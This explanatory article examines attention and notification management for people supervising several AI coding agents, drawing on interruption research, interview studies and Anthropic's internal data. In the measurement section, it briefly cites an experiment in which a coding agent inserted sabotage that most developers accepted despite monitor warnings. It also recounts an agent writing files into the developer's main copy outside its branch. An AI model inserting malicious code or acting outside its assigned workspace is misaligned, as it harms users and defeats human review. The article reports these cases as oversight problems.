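# Managing notifications and attention when supervising many AI agents at once

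## What agents ask of the person who runs them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor or a web browser. A coding agent reads and changes a program's files, runs the tests, and tries again when they fail. A research agent searches the web, reads what it finds, and writes up an answer. Either kind can work for a good while without help, so one person can supervise several at once. The supervisor starts the agents, answers them when they stop, and judges their results. It is hard to hear about what matters soon enough and still get work done in between.

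Each agent works in a session, which is one run on one task with its own conversation and working files. Products for running several coding sessions side by side are now common. VentureBeat mentions Google's Jules, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. For *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 people in their own research organisation who regularly work this way, and eight of them usually had three sessions going.

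### Where a session runs

A local session runs on the developer's own machine, usually in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. The agent can use the developer's files, settings and tools, but the machine has to stay on. In Claude Code, a developer can send a local session to the background, where it keeps running after the terminal window closes. Shutting down the laptop stops the session, but according to Anthropic, it survives sleep and resumes when the laptop wakes.

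A cloud session runs on a remote computer. In Anthropic's version, the service copies the code into an isolated virtual machine. The agent works there, then uploads its changes as a separate branch (a parallel version of the code) for the developer to review. The developer can close the laptop and answer the agent from a phone.

This mostly leaves the developer with less to worry about, but the virtual machine shuts down after a period of inactivity. Anthropic counts some kinds of waiting for a person as inactivity, including waiting for approval to use a connected outside service. When the developer reopens the session, the conversation comes back, but commands that were still running do not, and any helper agents have stopped. A cloud agent can also keep running but lose access to files on the user's computer, as the cloud version of Cowork, another Anthropic agent product, does when the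 user closes the desktop app.

### Five events on three tickets

A hypothetical developer has three tickets, or written work items. At nine o'clock she starts an agent on each. The first is to fix invoices that show the wrong total after a refund, the second is to upgrade the library the program uses to access its database, and the third is to find out why the tests have become slow. Each agent runs for 12 minutes on average before it needs something from her. She then spends 2 minutes recalling the task and 4 minutes on the request. In between, she writes a design document.

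An event is a change in a session that may matter to the person running it, and there are five kinds. Developers in Long and colleagues' study named four signals that most often made them step in: a completion, a request for clarification, an error and an unexpected delay. The fifth kind is a permission request. Anthropic and GitHub, which runs a widely used site for storing code, both include permission requests in their coding agents' notifications.

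An agent sometimes stops with a question and can't continue until the person running it answers. An invoice agent, for example, may need to know whether a refund belongs to the month of the sale or the month of the repayment, when nothing in the code settles it. If the person doesn't notice the question, nothing breaks, but the session sits idle. makandra's *How to get notified when Claude Code needs your input* describes the frustration of returning to an agent and finding that it had needed input ten seconds into the task. Questions and errors needed immediate attention from the developers in Long and colleagues' study, but the developers missed these more often than anything else.

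Next, the upgrade agent wants to run a command that changes the layout of the test database, and her settings require her permission. If she doesn't notice the request, the agent sits idle, just as it would after asking a question. Claude Code has an overview screen where she can type a reply to a waiting session without opening it, but this works only for questions, not for permission prompts. Anthropic explains that a message typed in response to a permission prompt goes into a queue and the prompt stays open. If she types "yes, go ahead" and turns back to her document, the agent is still blocked.

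She opens the session properly and grants the permission. A few minutes later the connection to the model fails and the run ends in an error. (A failing test would not count as an event, because the agent handles those itself.) If she misses the error, a half-finished upgrade stays on the branch, and she could easily mistake it for a finished one. The overview screen lists finished, failed and stopped sessions together under "Completed", so she has to check the icon on each row to tell them apart.

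Meanwhile, the agent on the slow tests has launched a command that never returns. This is a stall, meaning the agent makes no progress and reports no problem. Of the five, it is the worst to overlook, because she may never get a signal. The notification types that Anthropic lists for Claude Code include permission requests, sessions waiting for input, and background sessions that finish or fail, but not stalls. Developers catch stalls by knowing how long tasks should take. Long and colleagues' examples include a deployment that should have taken two or three minutes but had run for more than ten. Closing the laptop can also cause a stall. A session that was mid-response when the machine went to sleep sometimes comes back unresponsive, and Claude Code restarts it only when somebody opens it.

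Finally, the invoice agent, which has its answer by now, reports that it has finished. This report can wait a while without harm, but nobody has checked the result, the agent is idle, and any ticket that depends on this one is still waiting. Her branch will also conflict with her colleagues' work if they change the same lines in the meantime. Anthropic notes that GitHub sends no signal when this happens, so even an agent instructed to look after the branch will not react until she tells it to.

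### Signals, screens and summaries

A notification is a signal that one of the five events has happened, but any of them can happen without one. For example, Claude Code sends notifications about background sessions only while the overview screen is open, so if the screen is closed, an agent can become blocked and no pop-up will appear.

An interruption is a notification that takes the supervisor's attention from what she was doing, such as a window that jumps in front of her design document. The small count of waiting sessions at the foot of a Claude Code terminal is a notification but not an interruption, because she can ignore it for half an hour.

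A dashboard, such as the overview screen, shows the current state of all sessions. The supervisor checks it when she chooses, so it doesn't help if she forgets to look. Without a dashboard, according to Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code*, people juggled terminal tabs and "an overloaded mental ledger" of what to tackle next. A digest is a written summary of what several sessions did, decided and still need. She can read it later, but it will always be a little out of date.

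### The two costs

Every choice about agent notifications is a tradeoff between interruption and delay. An immediate notification breaks the supervisor's concentration, while a delayed one leaves an agent idle or a result unseen.

The dilemma is older than AI coding. McFarlane (1997), in *Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, a report for the US Naval Research Laboratory, traced it to software that works partly on its own. Such software frees its user to do other things, so it has to interrupt those things whenever it needs the user. McFarlane and Latorella (2002), in *The Scope and Importance of Human Interruption in Human-Computer Interaction Design*, observe that busy people with important jobs want their computers to interrupt them, though this seems absurd at first. They need to concentrate to make good decisions, but they also need to stay informed, and often the job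 depends on it.

McFarlane's standard example of the damage an interruption can do is a Northwest airliner leaving Detroit. An air traffic controller interrupted the crew's preflight checklist with new taxiing instructions and a warning of possible wind shear. The crew never went back to the checklist and took off with the flaps in the wrong position. When the emergency came, they mistook it for wind shear, and the plane crashed. The case is instructive because withholding the controller's message would also have carried a risk.

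If the developer answers the refund question straight away, she spends 4 minutes handling it and 2 on recall, and she may lose her train of thought in the design document. If she leaves it until 9:50, the agent is held up for 40 minutes, as long as three of its usual stretches of work. A blocked agent loses every minute of a delay, while a delay may make almost no difference to a finished result. All 14 developers interviewed by Long and colleagues described a burden of this sort, though interviews cannot establish how large it is.

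### McFarlane's four methods

McFarlane sorted the possible ways of coordinating an interruption into four.

The developer must deal with an immediate interruption as soon as it arrives. For example, a permission request might fill her screen and block her document until she answers it. With a negotiated interruption, the system tells her that something is waiting and lets her choose when to respond. She might see "invoice agent has a question" in the corner of her screen and finish her paragraph first. A mediated interruption goes through an intermediary, such as a program that detects she is typing fast and holds the question until she pauses, or a coordinating agent that answers what it can and passes on the rest. Bounded deferral, which sets a maximum delay, is a form of mediated interruption. A scheduled interruption comes at a time fixed in advance, such as when all three agents' requests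 appear together every half hour.

McFarlane (1999), in *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, reported the first experiment to compare all four methods of coordinating interruptions, and McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, gave the full analysis. The 36 participants, mostly engineering students, played a video game in which diplomats jump from an embassy and stretcher-bearers have to bounce each one three times to safety. In each round of four and a half minutes, 59 diplomats jumped and 80 small puzzles arrived in which the player had to match a shape or a colour. While a puzzle was on the screen, it hid the game completely, but the game kept running.

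The versions differed only in how they handled the puzzles. In the immediate version, each puzzle took over the screen as soon as it arrived. In the negotiated version, the screen flashed for 150 milliseconds and the player decided when to switch, in either direction. The mediated version counted the diplomats in the air and held puzzles back while there were many, unless more than six puzzles had piled up. The scheduled version released the accumulated puzzles every 25 seconds. In every version except the negotiated one, players had to clear the whole queue before returning to the game.

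| Measure | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomats saved | Negotiated | Scheduled |
| Fewest switches between tasks | Scheduled | Immediate |
| Fewest wrong matches | All except immediate | Immediate |
| Puzzles completed | Immediate, mediated | Scheduled, negotiated |
| Promptness on puzzles | Immediate | Scheduled, negotiated |
| Fewest stray key presses | Negotiated, scheduled | Immediate |

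People saved fewer diplomats under all four methods than when they played without interruptions. McFarlane advised letting people negotiate interruptions, except when small differences in promptness are critical, in which case he advised interrupting immediately. He tested the differences using each participant's ranking of the methods, so the results are stronger evidence for the order of the methods than for the size of the differences between them.

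Negotiation had a drawback, which McFarlane attributed to procrastination. Players who controlled the timing did not use the extra time to match more carefully. McFarlane also noticed, but did not test statistically, that players who had opened the queue often felt bound to empty it, even though they were free to return to the game.

Seventeen of the 36 participants liked negotiation best, but nine ranked it third or last. People tended to do best in the game under the method they preferred, which is a decent argument for letting supervisors choose. Asking supervisors beforehand how well they cope with interruptions is less promising, because participants' self-assessments did not correlate strongly with performance.

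All this evidence comes from students playing a game for two hours, and unlike most of a developer's work, the game could not pause. Puzzles arrived every 3.4 seconds on average, so a 25-second wait built up about seven of them, and players had to work through the pile while diplomats fell unseen. That probably explains much of the scheduled method's poor showing. A developer can leave a design document to clear a batch of requests and find it unchanged when she returns, so the experiment is weak evidence against batches and digests. It may also understate the harm of negotiation, because postponing a puzzle only made it late, while postponing a question keeps an agent idle until the developer answers. Procrastination that looked tolerable in the game could easily become the largest source of lost time in running agents.

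## Measuring how much attention the agents take

A supervisor who feels overloaded often can't say why. She may have too many requests, or a reasonable number that she notices late, or more finished work than she has time to check. Better notifications would help her notice requests sooner, but they wouldn't reduce the amount of work to check. She can find out which problem she has by keeping a log for a week.

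### The event log

The supervisor logs each event on one line, with its type, when it arose, when she noticed it, when she answered it, how many minutes it took her, and whether it needed a person at all. The session history usually shows when the event arose and when work resumed, so she can fill in those times afterwards. Only she can record when she noticed the event, because software can record when a window opened but not when she took in its contents.

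The minutes logged for each request should include the time spent recalling the task. The developer with the three tickets takes 4 minutes to handle a request and 2 to recall what it is about, so if she times only the handling, she understates the load by a third. A request counts as answered when the agent can continue, so a typed reply that leaves a permission prompt open doesn't count. A stall has no obvious beginning, so she logs its start as the last time the agent made visible progress. For a finished task, her review counts as the answer.

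Her log for the first hour might look like this:

| Session | Event | Arose | Noticed | Answered | Her minutes | Needed a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices | Question | 9:10 | 9:14 | 9:20 | 6 | Yes |
| Upgrade | Permission request | 9:13 | 9:20 | 9:24 | 4 | No |
| Slow tests | Stall | 9:15 | 9:56 | 10:05 | 9 | Yes |
| Upgrade | Error | 9:29 | 9:50 | 9:56 | 6 | No |
| Invoices | Completion | 9:37 | 9:50 | 10:25 | 5 | Yes |

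She enters "no" for the permission request because she would have allowed any command on the test database and could have said so in advance. The error was a dropped connection, and a script could have restarted the run.

### What to compute from it

**Requests per hour.** Five events arose in the hour, and she spent 30 minutes dealing with them. A low rate may mean that agents are sitting idle, because an agent that is waiting for her can't make another request. If she had answered everything immediately, each agent would have alternated between 12 minutes of work and 6 minutes of her attention, and the three agents would have made ten requests an hour. So the rate should rise as she gets faster at answering.

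**Idle share** is the time that sessions spend waiting for her, divided by the total time they are open. Three sessions open for an hour make 180 session-minutes. By ten o'clock the invoice session had waited 33 minutes, the upgrade session 38 and the slow-tests session 45, a total of 116 minutes, or 64%. (The stall counts because work would not have resumed until she stepped in.) If she treats the invoice session as closed when the agent finished, the share is 93 minutes out of 157, or 59%. Either definition works if she uses it consistently.

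She measures the **age of the oldest unanswered request** at a particular moment. At 9:45 it was 16 minutes, for the upgrade agent's error. The stall was already 30 minutes old, but she could only work that out later. The measure is useful because averages hide long waits. The four events that stopped an agent mid-task caused an average wait of about 25 minutes, but the individual waits were 10, 11, 27 and 50 minutes.

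**Finished but unreviewed tasks.** There was one such task at ten o'clock. The trend over the week matters more than the number at any moment. If the number keeps growing, she is starting work faster than she can check it.

She can also use the log to split each wait at the moment she noticed the problem. Those four waits total 98 minutes, and 73 of those passed before she knew anything was wrong. Better signals could have saved some of the 73 minutes but none of the other 25. Long gaps between noticing and answering, like the 35 minutes before she reviewed the invoice work, may have a good reason or may be the procrastination that McFarlane saw when players chose when to be interrupted. The two events that didn't need a person took 10 of her 30 minutes, so she could have saved a third of the effort by changing her settings.

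One hour is far too small a sample, so the log should run for a week. Even then, she can't judge from the entries whether her answers were good. Long and colleagues cite an experiment in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to detect sabotage that a coding agent had inserted. Even with explicit warnings from a monitor, 56% accepted the malicious code and reported that they "didn't dwell on" the alerts. An event log would record a warning like that as promptly noticed and answered.

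### Anthropic's study of its own staff

Anthropic has measured some of the same quantities across its whole company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) described how agents had changed the work of the firm's employees. The study used personnel records, agent telemetry (automatic records of what the agents did), calendars, workplace chat, scorecards filled in by hiring managers, and interviews with 17 employees, according to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026).

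By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic, which employees start and direct, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. In the research organisation the ratio was 19 to 1, according to PyTorchKR's *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, notes that these ratios exclude agents that run without anyone directing them.

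Yet Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the elapsed time waiting for a person's input. The hypothetical developer's figure of 64% is better than that.

The two figures are odd together. If the six hours are hours of actual work, and work fills only a fifth of the time that sessions are open, then there are about thirty hours of open session for every hour an employee works. But the developers Long and colleagues interviewed usually had three sessions going. Sessions left open overnight or abandoned may explain part of the gap. Alternatively, the six hours may include waiting, in which case agents do only about 1.2 hours of actual work per employee hour. Either way, 80% is a poor estimate of how much useful work was held up, because it includes waiting that delays nothing, such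 as when somebody gets what they wanted and leaves the session open over lunch.

Wilmers and colleagues also estimated how much of the staff's use of agents is "meta-work", their term for managing agents. It rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions. Lorin Hochstein, who blogs about software and its failures, reports in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (2026) that the infrastructure group had the highest share, at 29%. His examples include writing specifications for runs with several agents, giving agents performance reviews, and setting up one agent to sort the requests of others. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage, describes the 22% as a share of employees' time. That would be a much stronger finding. A session can last two minutes or two hours, and an employee in a meeting may not be in a session at all.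 The figure also depends on how the analysis sorted summaries of the chats.

Wilmers and colleagues estimated how long a person would need to read everything their agents wrote in a week. They used the average output per session in tokens, the word fragments that language models produce, and assumed 0.75 words per token and a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein gives the results for four departments. The last column below is calculated from the hours and the assumed reading speed.

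| Department | Hours of reading per week | Share of a 40-hour week | Words per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% | 180,000 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% | 390,000 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% | 645,000 |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% | 6,360,000 |

At the assumed reading speed, an engineer would need 420 hours to read everything the agents write in a week, which has only 168 hours. Engineers don't need to read it all, because much of what a coding agent writes is only briefly useful, and a passing test can replace pages of explanation. But reading even one word in twenty would take 21 hours a week. The assumed speed is also high for code. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that a focused person reads 20 to 40 lines of code a minute, while an agent writes 140 to 200.

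Anthropic sells these agents, so a finding that people can't keep up with them flatters the company. Bot Mutiny notes that outside researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the study's motives and framing, when a stock market listing was possible within weeks. Anthropic is also an extreme case because it has early access to its own models and its staff use them for nearly everything. The figures are best read as showing where heavy use can lead.

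### Whether idle agents matter

Hochstein observes that the study never discusses whether keeping agents busy is important to the business. This is a serious objection because a waiting agent generates no text and costs almost nothing, unlike an idle employee, who still draws a salary. A high idle rate alone is therefore not a good reason for people to reorganise their day around keeping agents running.

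Wilmers and colleagues have evidence that agents raise output. They compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. According to PyTorchKR's summary, engineers added much more code after adopting agents, and colleagues deleted or reverted agent-written code no more often than code written by people. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that the timing of adoption was not random, so the most productive engineers may have started first. Even if agents did raise output, the study compares having agents with not having them, so it doesn't show how much an engineer would gain by making agents wait less.

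Two of the developers Long and colleagues interviewed connected late noticing with lost productivity, and one called it "wasting my agent's time". But an agent's lost time matters only if a person or another task needed the result sooner.

So the idle share in the supervisor's log is a weak target on its own. She could lower it without getting more done, for example by giving the agents longer, vaguer tasks so that they come back less often. A column for what each wait held up would help. Suppose a colleague can't start until the library upgrade is ready, while the report on the slow tests is for a meeting next week. Then the 27 minutes that an error stopped the upgrade agent did more harm than the 50 minutes of the stall, even though the stall adds more to the idle share.

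The number of requests agents make is a poor guide to how important those requests are. Hochstein quotes an engineer in the Anthropic study who compared agents to small children who raise the alarm as forcefully when they want a juice box opened as when they have cut a finger.

### What developers say they miss

The best evidence so far on which events people overlook comes from Long and colleagues, since totals for a whole company don't show this. They interviewed 14 people in June 2026, ten of whom had run parallel sessions more than 30 times. Half were doctoral students on research internships, and the rest were software engineers, senior researchers and engineering managers.

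Most participants ran two to four sessions at once. The most each had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, and five people reported a maximum of five. One also described handing small, self-contained issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. On average, participants did 45% of their coding in parallel sessions and 49% with a single agent.

Developers usually started a second session because they were waiting for the first one. Working in parallel seems to take no extra attention at first, since it fills time they would otherwise spend waiting, but that spare time soon disappears. A developer who ran five or six sessions reported "pretty much always answering questions from the machine" and compared it to coding full-time again.

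Even these experienced users usually found a missed question or error by accident, when they switched to another session and saw that it had stopped. One person missed alerts while absorbed in a single session. Turning away from the screens, even briefly, often led to missed alerts too.

Before testing their own dashboard in an experiment, Long and colleagues also surveyed the 16 participants. This group had much less practice, and 15 of them rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at parallel work.

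| Difficulty with parallel sessions | Developers reporting it, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reconstructing the decisions agents had made | 15 |
| Mental strain of switching between sessions | 14 |
| Overlapping or conflicting edits | 14 |
| Keeping track of the sessions | 11 |
| Missing a change in an agent's status | 11 |
| Recalling what had already been accomplished | 11 |
| Knowing when to intervene | 10 |

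Inexperience probably explains part of this, but the experienced interviewees described many of the same problems. More of the 16 had trouble working out what an agent had decided than had missed a status change, so a supervisor who fixes her notifications may still have the more common problem. These figures count people, not events, so a developer who misses one question a month and one who misses five a day could both appear in the same row.

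### Losing the request, the purpose or the outcome

People who write about "losing track" of their agents mean several different things, and a supervisor needs to know which one has happened to her.

The simplest case is a lost request, where the agent asks, nobody notices, and the session waits. This happened to the makandra developer and to the interviewee who kept finding stuck sessions. It appears in the log as a long gap between "arose" and "noticed". The damage is mostly delay, and it ends as soon as somebody looks.

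People can forget what a task is for even when every session is in plain view. In *Week 37*, Snijder (2026), head of AI at Info Support, described looking at a screen full of terminals and asking himself, in Dutch, "What were we doing again?" He had six agents working on jobs that seemed independent, including a deployment bug, some faulty web pages and a documentation tidy-up, and he did not know what half of them were doing. A developer interviewed by Long and colleagues had a milder version of this problem. After concentrating on one window, the developer could neither remember nor find the instructions given in another.

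Forgetting what a task is for is harder to detect than missing an agent's request. Snijder writes that starting each extra agent felt like a gain, but that a vague sense of being lost followed about an hour later, with no error message to mark it. The log shows this only indirectly, through the minutes spent on recall. If those climb from 2 to 5 over the week, the supervisor is probably running more tasks than she can keep in mind.

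Snijder lost track of outcomes as well. Some of his agents were editing the same working copy of the code, and one wrote files into his main copy instead of its own branch. Twice, something changed a setting in his version control system and blocked further work on the files. He suspected a parallel session but could not prove it, because with six processes working in one place he couldn't reconstruct which had done what. By his account, six agents produced a fraction of six times the work and left him with an afternoon of cleanup. He has since limited himself to two coding agents at a time.

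This is the worst kind of loss, because even after finding the right session, the supervisor still has to work out what changed and whether she wants it. A rising count of unreviewed tasks is an early warning, but it won't show when an agent finishes one task and quietly damages another. Snijder's account covers a single bad week of his own, and he wrote it with AI assistance from his daily journals and session summaries. It is useful mainly for its detailed record of the sequence of failures.

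Running many sessions doesn't always end this way. In *I Have Unlimited Execution Now. My Attention Ran Out First*, Jozefiak (2026) reported on 22 October 2026 that on some days he had more than 50 active threads open. He had worked like this for three or four months and enjoyed it. His agents often gathered their own context and handled the middle of a task without him, so he mostly came in at the end to test, approve and check quality. But he found the volume of checks tiring. He writes that one check took almost no effort, but fifty a day did. He made a hundred tiny decisions a day, with a change of context between them, and by the end of the week felt as though he had been in meetings the whole time.

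His case suggests that a supervisor can keep track of every request, purpose and outcome and still run out of energy. In her log, a high number of separate decisions would be the warning sign, even if each took under a minute.

### Evidence on fatigue

Jozefiak recognized his own experience in a March 2026 survey of 1,488 full-time US workers by researchers at the consulting firm BCG, who called the condition "AI brain fry". Of the respondents who used AI, 14% said they had experienced it. Mental fatigue was 12% higher among people who had to supervise AI closely, and they were 19% likelier to feel overloaded with information.

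Oversight could plausibly cause fatigue, but the survey can't establish that it does. People who supervise a lot of AI may have more demanding jobs, and may have been more tired before they started using agents. The survey also doesn't isolate people who run many agents in parallel, who are probably rare in any general sample. Jozefiak cites a PwC survey of 49,364 workers in 48 countries, in which only 22% used generative AI at work every day. Most of those presumably used a single chat window.

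Self-reports are reasonable evidence about tiredness, since people usually know when they are tired, but much weaker evidence about missed events. A developer can report a question she found late, but not an error she mistook for a finished task or a result she forgot she had asked for. So at the end of the week, she should go through the history of every session and add any events missing from her log.

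## What it costs to switch between agents, and when to wait instead

The developer with the three tickets spends 2 minutes recalling a task each time an agent needs her. Published figures for the time it takes to return to a task range from about two seconds to 25 minutes, mostly because researchers started and stopped timing at different points. She should switch to another session whenever she has to wait if returning really takes a few seconds, but hardly ever if it takes 25 minutes.

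### Why people lose the thread

Psychologists used to model suspended goals as a stack, like a pile of plates. When a person finishes the top one, the one underneath is still there, intact. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argued that people forget goals in the same way as they forget anything else. In their account, whichever goal is most active in memory directs what the person does. The activation of a goal, m, is

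m = ln(n / √T)

where n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind and T is the time since they formed it.

Suppose the developer is working out how refunds reach the monthly report. While she concentrates, n climbs quickly. When she turns to the upgrade agent, n stops rising but T keeps growing, and every doubling of T lowers m by about 0.35. The goal therefore loses as much activation between minutes one and two as between minutes six and twelve. On this curve, most of the loss comes soon after she leaves, and each further minute away adds less. Applying the curve to a morning of coding is a guess, because Altmann and Trafton tested their model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, where a goal may last only seconds.

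The old goal fades, and the upgrade goal also interferes with it because it is newer and more active. To recover the old goal, she needs a cue, something she associates with it. She has to have noticed the cue while the goal was still in her mind, and it has to be there when she comes back. It also has to point to that goal and few others, so a row of identical terminal windows is a poor cue. That may be part of why Snijder could look at his windows and not know what half the agents were doing.

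### Seconds in the laboratory

Resumption lag is the time between returning to an interrupted task and doing the first useful thing on it. Altmann and Trafton, in *Task Interruption*, measured it in 96 students who were allocating fuel and munitions to simulated tanks. Thirty times in an hour, a radar task took over the screen for 30 to 45 seconds. Afterwards the students took 3.8 seconds on average to make their first click, compared with 1.9 seconds between clicks at other times.

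The students had a warning of 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds before each interruption, during which the tank display stayed visible for half of them and went blank for the rest. Those who could still see the display resumed faster after an 8-second warning, but it made no difference after 2 or 4 seconds. This fits the idea that people use the time to attach their goal to something on the screen, though the effect was only borderline when the researchers combined all four groups. Trafton (2003) also found that people resumed faster after an 8-second warning than after none, but those who got no warning improved with practice.

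The interrupting task matters too. In *The Effect of Interruption Duration and Demand on Resuming Suspended Goals*, Monk, Trafton and Boehm-Davis (2008) found that people resumed a task more slowly after longer and more demanding interruptions. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found much the same with a different puzzle in *Interruption of the Tower of London Task*. So if the developer has to leave the invoice session, she should be able to resume it faster after approving a command elsewhere than after reviewing a large change to unfamiliar code.

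### Minutes at the keyboard

Programmers have far more to keep in mind than the students did, and in *Resumption Strategies for Interrupted Programming Tasks*, Parnin and Rugaber expected them to take minutes to recover from an interruption. The researchers analysed about 10,000 recorded programming sessions from 85 programmers doing their ordinary work. A new session began whenever a programmer came back after at least 15 minutes without activity. The researchers measured "edit lag", the time from the start of a session to the first edit.

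Programmers made an edit within the first minute in only 10% of the sessions that contained any editing. In about 30%, they took more than half an hour to make one. More detailed records from 12 of the programmers show that they started editing without looking at other parts of the code in only 7.5% of sessions, and that they typically visited several places first. They started editing much faster when they resumed in the same method (a named block of code) that they had last edited. They did this in only 17% of sessions, and 35% of those had an edit within a minute.

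Edit lag can be longer than resumption lag because it includes time spent thinking about new tasks. Someone who thinks about a new task for 40 minutes before editing has an edit lag of 40 minutes but has forgotten nothing. Parnin and Rugaber could not separate new tasks from resumed ones, so they describe their figures as an upper bound. The common claim that programmers need 15 minutes to recover has a weaker basis than it seems. Parnin's essay *Programmer Interrupted* describes it as a number that "gets tossed around", and adds that interviews with programmers gave a similar one.

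### Where the 23 minutes came from

The most famous figure comes from Gloria Mark of the University of California, Irvine. Her 2005 study with Gonzalez and Harris, *No Task Left Behind*, followed 24 managers, analysts and software developers at a company that provided technology and accounting services to bond managers. An observer sat with each person for about three days and timed each activity to the second. The researchers grouped the activities into "working spheres", roughly projects, and looked at what happened when something outside a project interrupted it.

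People returned to 77% of interrupted work on the same day, after an average of 25 minutes and 26 seconds. In between, they worked on an average of 2.26 other projects. The standard deviation was almost 55 minutes, so a few very long absences must have pulled the average up, and a typical return was probably much quicker.

The 23-minute figure appears in Mark's slides for a talk, *The Challenges of Multitasking* (2008), based on observations of 36 people. People resumed 81.9% of interrupted work the same day, after an average of 23 minutes 15 seconds. The blogger alexriosme writes in *Running five agents in parallel is being interrupted at scale* that the number came from a 2006 interview and that nobody has found a paper containing it. The slides aren't a paper, but they do show what she measured. In an interview with Gallup, Mark gave the same figure and added, "which I guess is not so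 long".

Mark was measuring how long people stayed away from a task. If someone left a spreadsheet for a 20-minute phone call and three minutes of email, then resumed exactly where she had left off, Mark would have recorded 23 minutes. People later retold this as the time needed to concentrate again. A web page at UC Irvine, Mark's own university, relays a *Forbes* article's claim that it takes over 23 minutes to "fully regain focus".

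The 2005 study is still useful for other reasons to someone supervising several agents. Participants said that working on several other things before returning to a task was very harmful, partly because newly opened windows hid the reminders of where they had been. Someone who leaves an agent to work is interrupting themselves, and participants took longer to return after interrupting themselves (29 minutes) than after being interrupted by someone else (just under 23), although the difference fell slightly short of statistical significance.

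### Coming back to a task that has moved on

In all these studies, the work mostly did not change while the person was away. The developer's design document is as she left it, but in ten minutes the invoice agent may have edited six files, dropped its first plan and filled the screen with new text, pushing what she would have recognised out of view. In another set of puzzle experiments, Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that people were slower to retrieve a suspended goal when the visual cues had changed after the interruption.

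Her resumption lag includes both remembering the task and catching up on what the agent did in her absence. Catching up takes longer the more the agent has produced. On the other hand, her first useful action may be answering one question, which is easier than editing code. Two minutes is a reasonable assumption for her lag, but no published study has measured it for people supervising agents.

### The Sidecar study

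*Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) examines what people do while a single agent works for a minute or so. The team, mostly at Google DeepMind, first interviewed 12 regular users of agents at a large technology company. The users could rarely tell how long a wait would last. One said an agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent work. This occasionally let them catch a mistake, such as an agent looking in the wrong folder, but mostly felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work, and seven reported using their phones or social media. One said opening Twitter was the worst choice because it took more time than intended.

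The team then built Sidecar, a second chat window beside the agent's own. A separate AI model reads the agent's conversation, its reasoning and the code or video it is producing. The window lists decisions the agent made that the user never specified, such as a formula for how many dishes a party needs, along with ideas worth exploring. The user can open an item, ask questions about it, or draft the next instruction. Sidecar can't change the agent's work and doesn't show pop-ups.

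Sixteen people from a large technology company tried Sidecar. Eight made short promotional videos with an AI model, and eight built small web applications with a coding agent. Each person did one 15-minute task with Sidecar and one without, in varying order. The researchers told them to behave as they normally would during waits, and recorded 119 waits with a median length of a little over a minute.

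Participants spent 35% of their waiting time on other browser tabs without Sidecar and 13% with it. They left the agent's tab in 26 of 56 waits without Sidecar and in 7 of 63 with it. They also rated both experiences on scales from 1 to 7. The table's last column shows whether each difference remained statistically significant after correcting for the number of questions.

| Participants' ratings (median) | Without Sidecar | With Sidecar | Significant? |
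|---|---|---|---|
| My attention drifted away | 6 | 3 | Yes |
| I made more progress while the agent worked | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| I felt involved in what the AI was doing | 3.5 | 5 | Yes |
| I considered alternatives I would not have thought of | 4 | 6 | Yes |
| Mental demand | 2.5 | 5 | Yes |
| I understood what the AI was doing | 4.5 | 5 | No |
| I noticed choices I had not asked for | 5 | 6 | No |

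The last two rows are disappointing, because showing people the agent's decisions was one of Sidecar's main purposes. But in interviews, six participants said they had discovered unwanted decisions while the agent was still working, and one described using such a warning to stop a run early.

The rise in mental demand is also a drawback. Participants had to work out what each suggestion meant and how it related to the agent's work, and some felt pushed to think too many steps ahead. Jozefiak's fifty small checks a day were tiring, and reading suggestions during fifty waits might be too. One person interviewed at the start said that "not every window of time needs to be filled".

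Pu and colleagues acknowledge that these were short, assigned tasks with little at stake, that five participants mentioned the novelty of the tool, and that the experiment can't show which part of Sidecar made the difference. They didn't assess whether the finished videos and applications were better. The 35% and 13% figures also leave out some distractions. For example, one participant picked up a phone so that the agent could stay on the screen.

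### Staying with one agent or starting another

Pu and colleagues argue that leaving an agent differs from an ordinary interruption because the agent may finish, stall or ask something at any moment, so the person has to keep monitoring it while doing something else. Six participants described being pulled out of a side task to check on the agent, and one said "your vigilance is everywhere". This is a good argument for staying, but the experiment compared Sidecar with no help at all and didn't test the obvious alternative, a second agent session. Four participants said they normally ran several agents at once.

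The blogger alexriosme makes a stronger case against filling waits with other sessions. If five agents each finish a task every 20 minutes, one of them finishes every 4 minutes on average. The supervisor then has to understand unfamiliar code, which never becomes automatic because every change is new. If it takes 10 to 15 minutes to get back into a piece of work, a supervisor who switches every 4 minutes never fully understands any of it.

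The calculation depends heavily on how long it takes to resume work after each result. At 10 minutes each, fifteen results an hour would require 150 minutes of recovery in every hour. Perhaps people who run five agents really never catch up, but the 10 to 15 minutes may be too high an estimate. The blogger takes it from Parnin's research, where edit lag includes time spent thinking about new tasks. At 2 minutes each, recovery would still take half of every hour.

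The case for switching is that watching an agent achieves little. Most of the developers interviewed by Long and colleagues first opened a second session because they were waiting for the first, and someone who watches a whole 12-minute run has probably wasted most of that time. Even alexriosme accepts that some work runs well in parallel, such as mechanical changes and library upgrades that a good set of tests can check. Much of the disagreement disappears once the length of the wait is clear. Pu and colleagues studied waits of about a minute, which is rarely long enough to make switching to demanding work worthwhile.

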